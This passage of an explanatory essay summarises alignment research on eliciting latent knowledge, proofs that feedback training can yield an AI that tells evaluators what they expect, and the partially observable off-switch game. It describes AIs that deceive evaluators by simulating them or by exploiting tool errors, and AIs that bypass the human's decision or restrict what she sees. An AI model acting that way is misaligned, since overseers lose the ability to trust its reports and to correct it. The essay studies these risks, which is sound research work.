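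Knowing what an AI knows today also doesn't reveal everything it will do later. An AI might behave well until it sees the factors of a particular 617-digit number, like the obfuscated thief that Bobble could sell to Alice. Until then, the AI doesn't really know that it will turn on anyone, so an overseer who knows everything it knows wouldn't know this either. Christiano has suggested training a second AI to look for situations in which the first would misbehave. Since the second AI can't factor the number either, it would be allowed to describe a situation ("someone has factored this number") without producing the factors.

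### When the AI models its overseer

An overseer could train an AI to answer questions honestly instead of trying to match everything it knows. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. A planning program uses the model to search for actions whose predicted results look good. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really happening. A model that predicts the footage correctly may in some sense know about the tampering, but the footage doesn't show it. Such knowledge is latent, meaning that it is about something hidden from the person who asks.

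The developers could ask the model what is really happening and reward the answers they judge correct. A model can do well by reporting what it knows, or by working out what a person with the same footage would conclude and giving that answer. Christiano and colleagues call the second kind of model a human simulator. Both kinds give the same answers as long as the people judge correctly. But if someone has tampered with the cameras, the first kind reports the tampering, while the human simulator answers that everyone is fine.

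With a human simulator, the roles in Taylor's story are reversed, and the AI models the overseer. Its answers to the overseer's questions reveal only what the overseer would have believed anyway, so the AI's own knowledge stays private.

Economists have long had ways to make people reveal private information. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, everyone does best by bidding what the item is worth to them. Friedl and colleagues explain that this doesn't solve the problem for AI, because the auction works by giving the winner the item, while an AI in everyday use usually gets no reward for each honest answer. Its training therefore has to produce honesty that lasts when nobody is checking or rewarding it.

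### What feedback alone can't guarantee

Friedl and colleagues set out to prove what training of this kind can and can't achieve. They describe the AI's surroundings with a causal influence diagram, a set of variables joined by arrows from causes to effects, with special nodes for the AI's decisions and its reward. In their main example, an AI receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed and answers questions about the weather. Nobody measures sunshine, so the developers can't make the reward depend on it directly, but the AI may be able to infer it from its effects on the measurements.

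An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the AI's own best guess. If a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time, he will sometimes make an honest call that isn't truthful. An AI is robustly capable if it earns as much reward as possible under every change to its surroundings. Suppose the AI learns that the wind gauge has jammed and always shows no wind. If its reward depends on the real wind, a robustly capable AI stops relying on the gauge and estimates the wind from the other measurements.

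Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable settings, a sufficiently capable AI with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful. It therefore seems reasonable to train for honesty by rewarding true answers, which requires an evaluator to judge which answers are true. Their next two theorems cover evaluators who can make mistakes.

The first covers an evaluator whose mistakes during training the AI can learn to predict. Suppose an AI has to say whether programs contain bugs, and the engineer who checks its answers always misses one type of bug. The AI loses reward whenever it reports that type, so it does best by predicting the engineer's verdict. Every robustly capable AI will therefore be dishonest about those programs. Random slips don't have this effect. If the engineer marks 5% of answers wrongly at random, the AI can't predict which ones, and the honest answer still earns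 the most on average.

The second theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Suppose the developers train the AI on 10,000 programs simple enough for the engineer to judge correctly every time. If the training method could produce any AI that does as well as possible on those programs, it could produce one that simulates the engineer.

The proof compares two goals. An AI with the first goal gives the true answer, and an AI with the second gives the answer that the engineer would give. These answers are the same for all 10,000 training programs, so both AIs get the same perfect score. Later, someone shows them a program with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find. The first AI reports the bug, and the second answers that the program is fine. Another million simple programs wouldn't help distinguish the two AIs, because they would agree on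 those as well.

The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows that this kind of training can't guarantee an honest AI, but it doesn't show that an honest one is unlikely. It relies on the assumption that the training method is indifferent, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce any AI with the best possible score. Real training methods favour some networks over others with the same score, but the theorem doesn't settle whether they favour honest networks or simulators. If the developers knew that their method favoured honest networks, the assumption would fail.

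It also applies only to training that rewards an AI based on its behaviour. Two AIs that give the same 10,000 answers may calculate them differently, and a method that examines their internal workings could in principle reward the honest one. Friedl and colleagues suggest studying feedback from interpretability tools in future work. The tools would have to be reliable, because if an AI could learn to predict a tool's mistakes, training might teach it to exploit them, as it does with the engineer's mistakes.

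The proofs leave out one difficulty that Christiano raised. They assume that the AI and the developers use the same variables to think about the world, so every question has a clear meaning for both. An AI that reasons like the stock market program might have no variable that corresponds to the question. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that it is then hard even to say what an honest answer would be.

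### A well-meaning AI with private information

An AI's private information can weaken human control even if the AI wants exactly what the human wants. In the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, an AI can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. The AI and the human have the same payoffs. If the human is rational and knows everything the AI knows, the AI never gains by acting before she decides.

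Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2025), give each side information that the other lacks. In their first example, a human wants to delete some files, and her computer runs either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system. She knows which, but the AI doesn't. The AI writes a program to delete the files, and the program works on only one of the two versions. The AI knows which one, but the human doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the program has these payoffs:

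| | Program written for 1.0 | Program written for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the program has a payoff of 0. If the AI always waits, the human does best to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0. The average payoff is then (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

They can do better if the AI runs every program written for 1.0 without asking and waits only with those written for 2.0. The human again approves only on version 2.0. The average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, the highest they can achieve without talking to each other. So the AI sometimes bypasses the human, even though she is rational and they have the same goal. By waiting, the AI also tells her that the program is for version 2.0.

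If the AI could say which kind of program it had written, it could always wait. The human would then approve exactly the programs that work on her computer, and the average would be (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an AI that can tell the human everything it has observed never needs to bypass her. The same is true if its observations contain nothing useful beyond what she already knows.

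Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. A second example has three versions of the operating system and two types of program, with all six combinations equally likely.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose the human sees only the first digit of the version number. The AI then does best to wait with both types, and she approves only on version 2.0, for an average of 1. If she sees the whole number, she can tell 1.0 from 1.1, and the AI does best to run type A without asking and wait only with type B. She then knows that any program she has to decide on is type B, so she can block it on version 1.0 and approve it on the other two. The average is 4/3, compared with 7/6 if the AI waited every time. Seeing the whole number therefore leads the AI to let her decide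 half as often.

A message channel can have the same effect if it is too narrow to carry everything the AI has observed. Extra messages never lower the best achievable payoff, but the new best plan may involve less waiting.

These plans rely on the human to understand what the AI's waiting implies. Garber and colleagues also consider a human who ignores this and decides only from her own observations. Giving her more information can still make the AI wait less, and it can now also lower the payoff. An AI that could choose what such a human sees might therefore have a reason to show her less, even though it shares her goals.

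The AI in these games maximises the human's payoff, but Garber and colleagues point out that a payoff function may not capture everything people care about. An AI that bypasses the off switch to maximise the stated payoff could therefore do something the human would have stopped. Garber and colleagues don't know how often situations like their examples occur in practice, and their model covers only a single decision with no penalty for asking the human.
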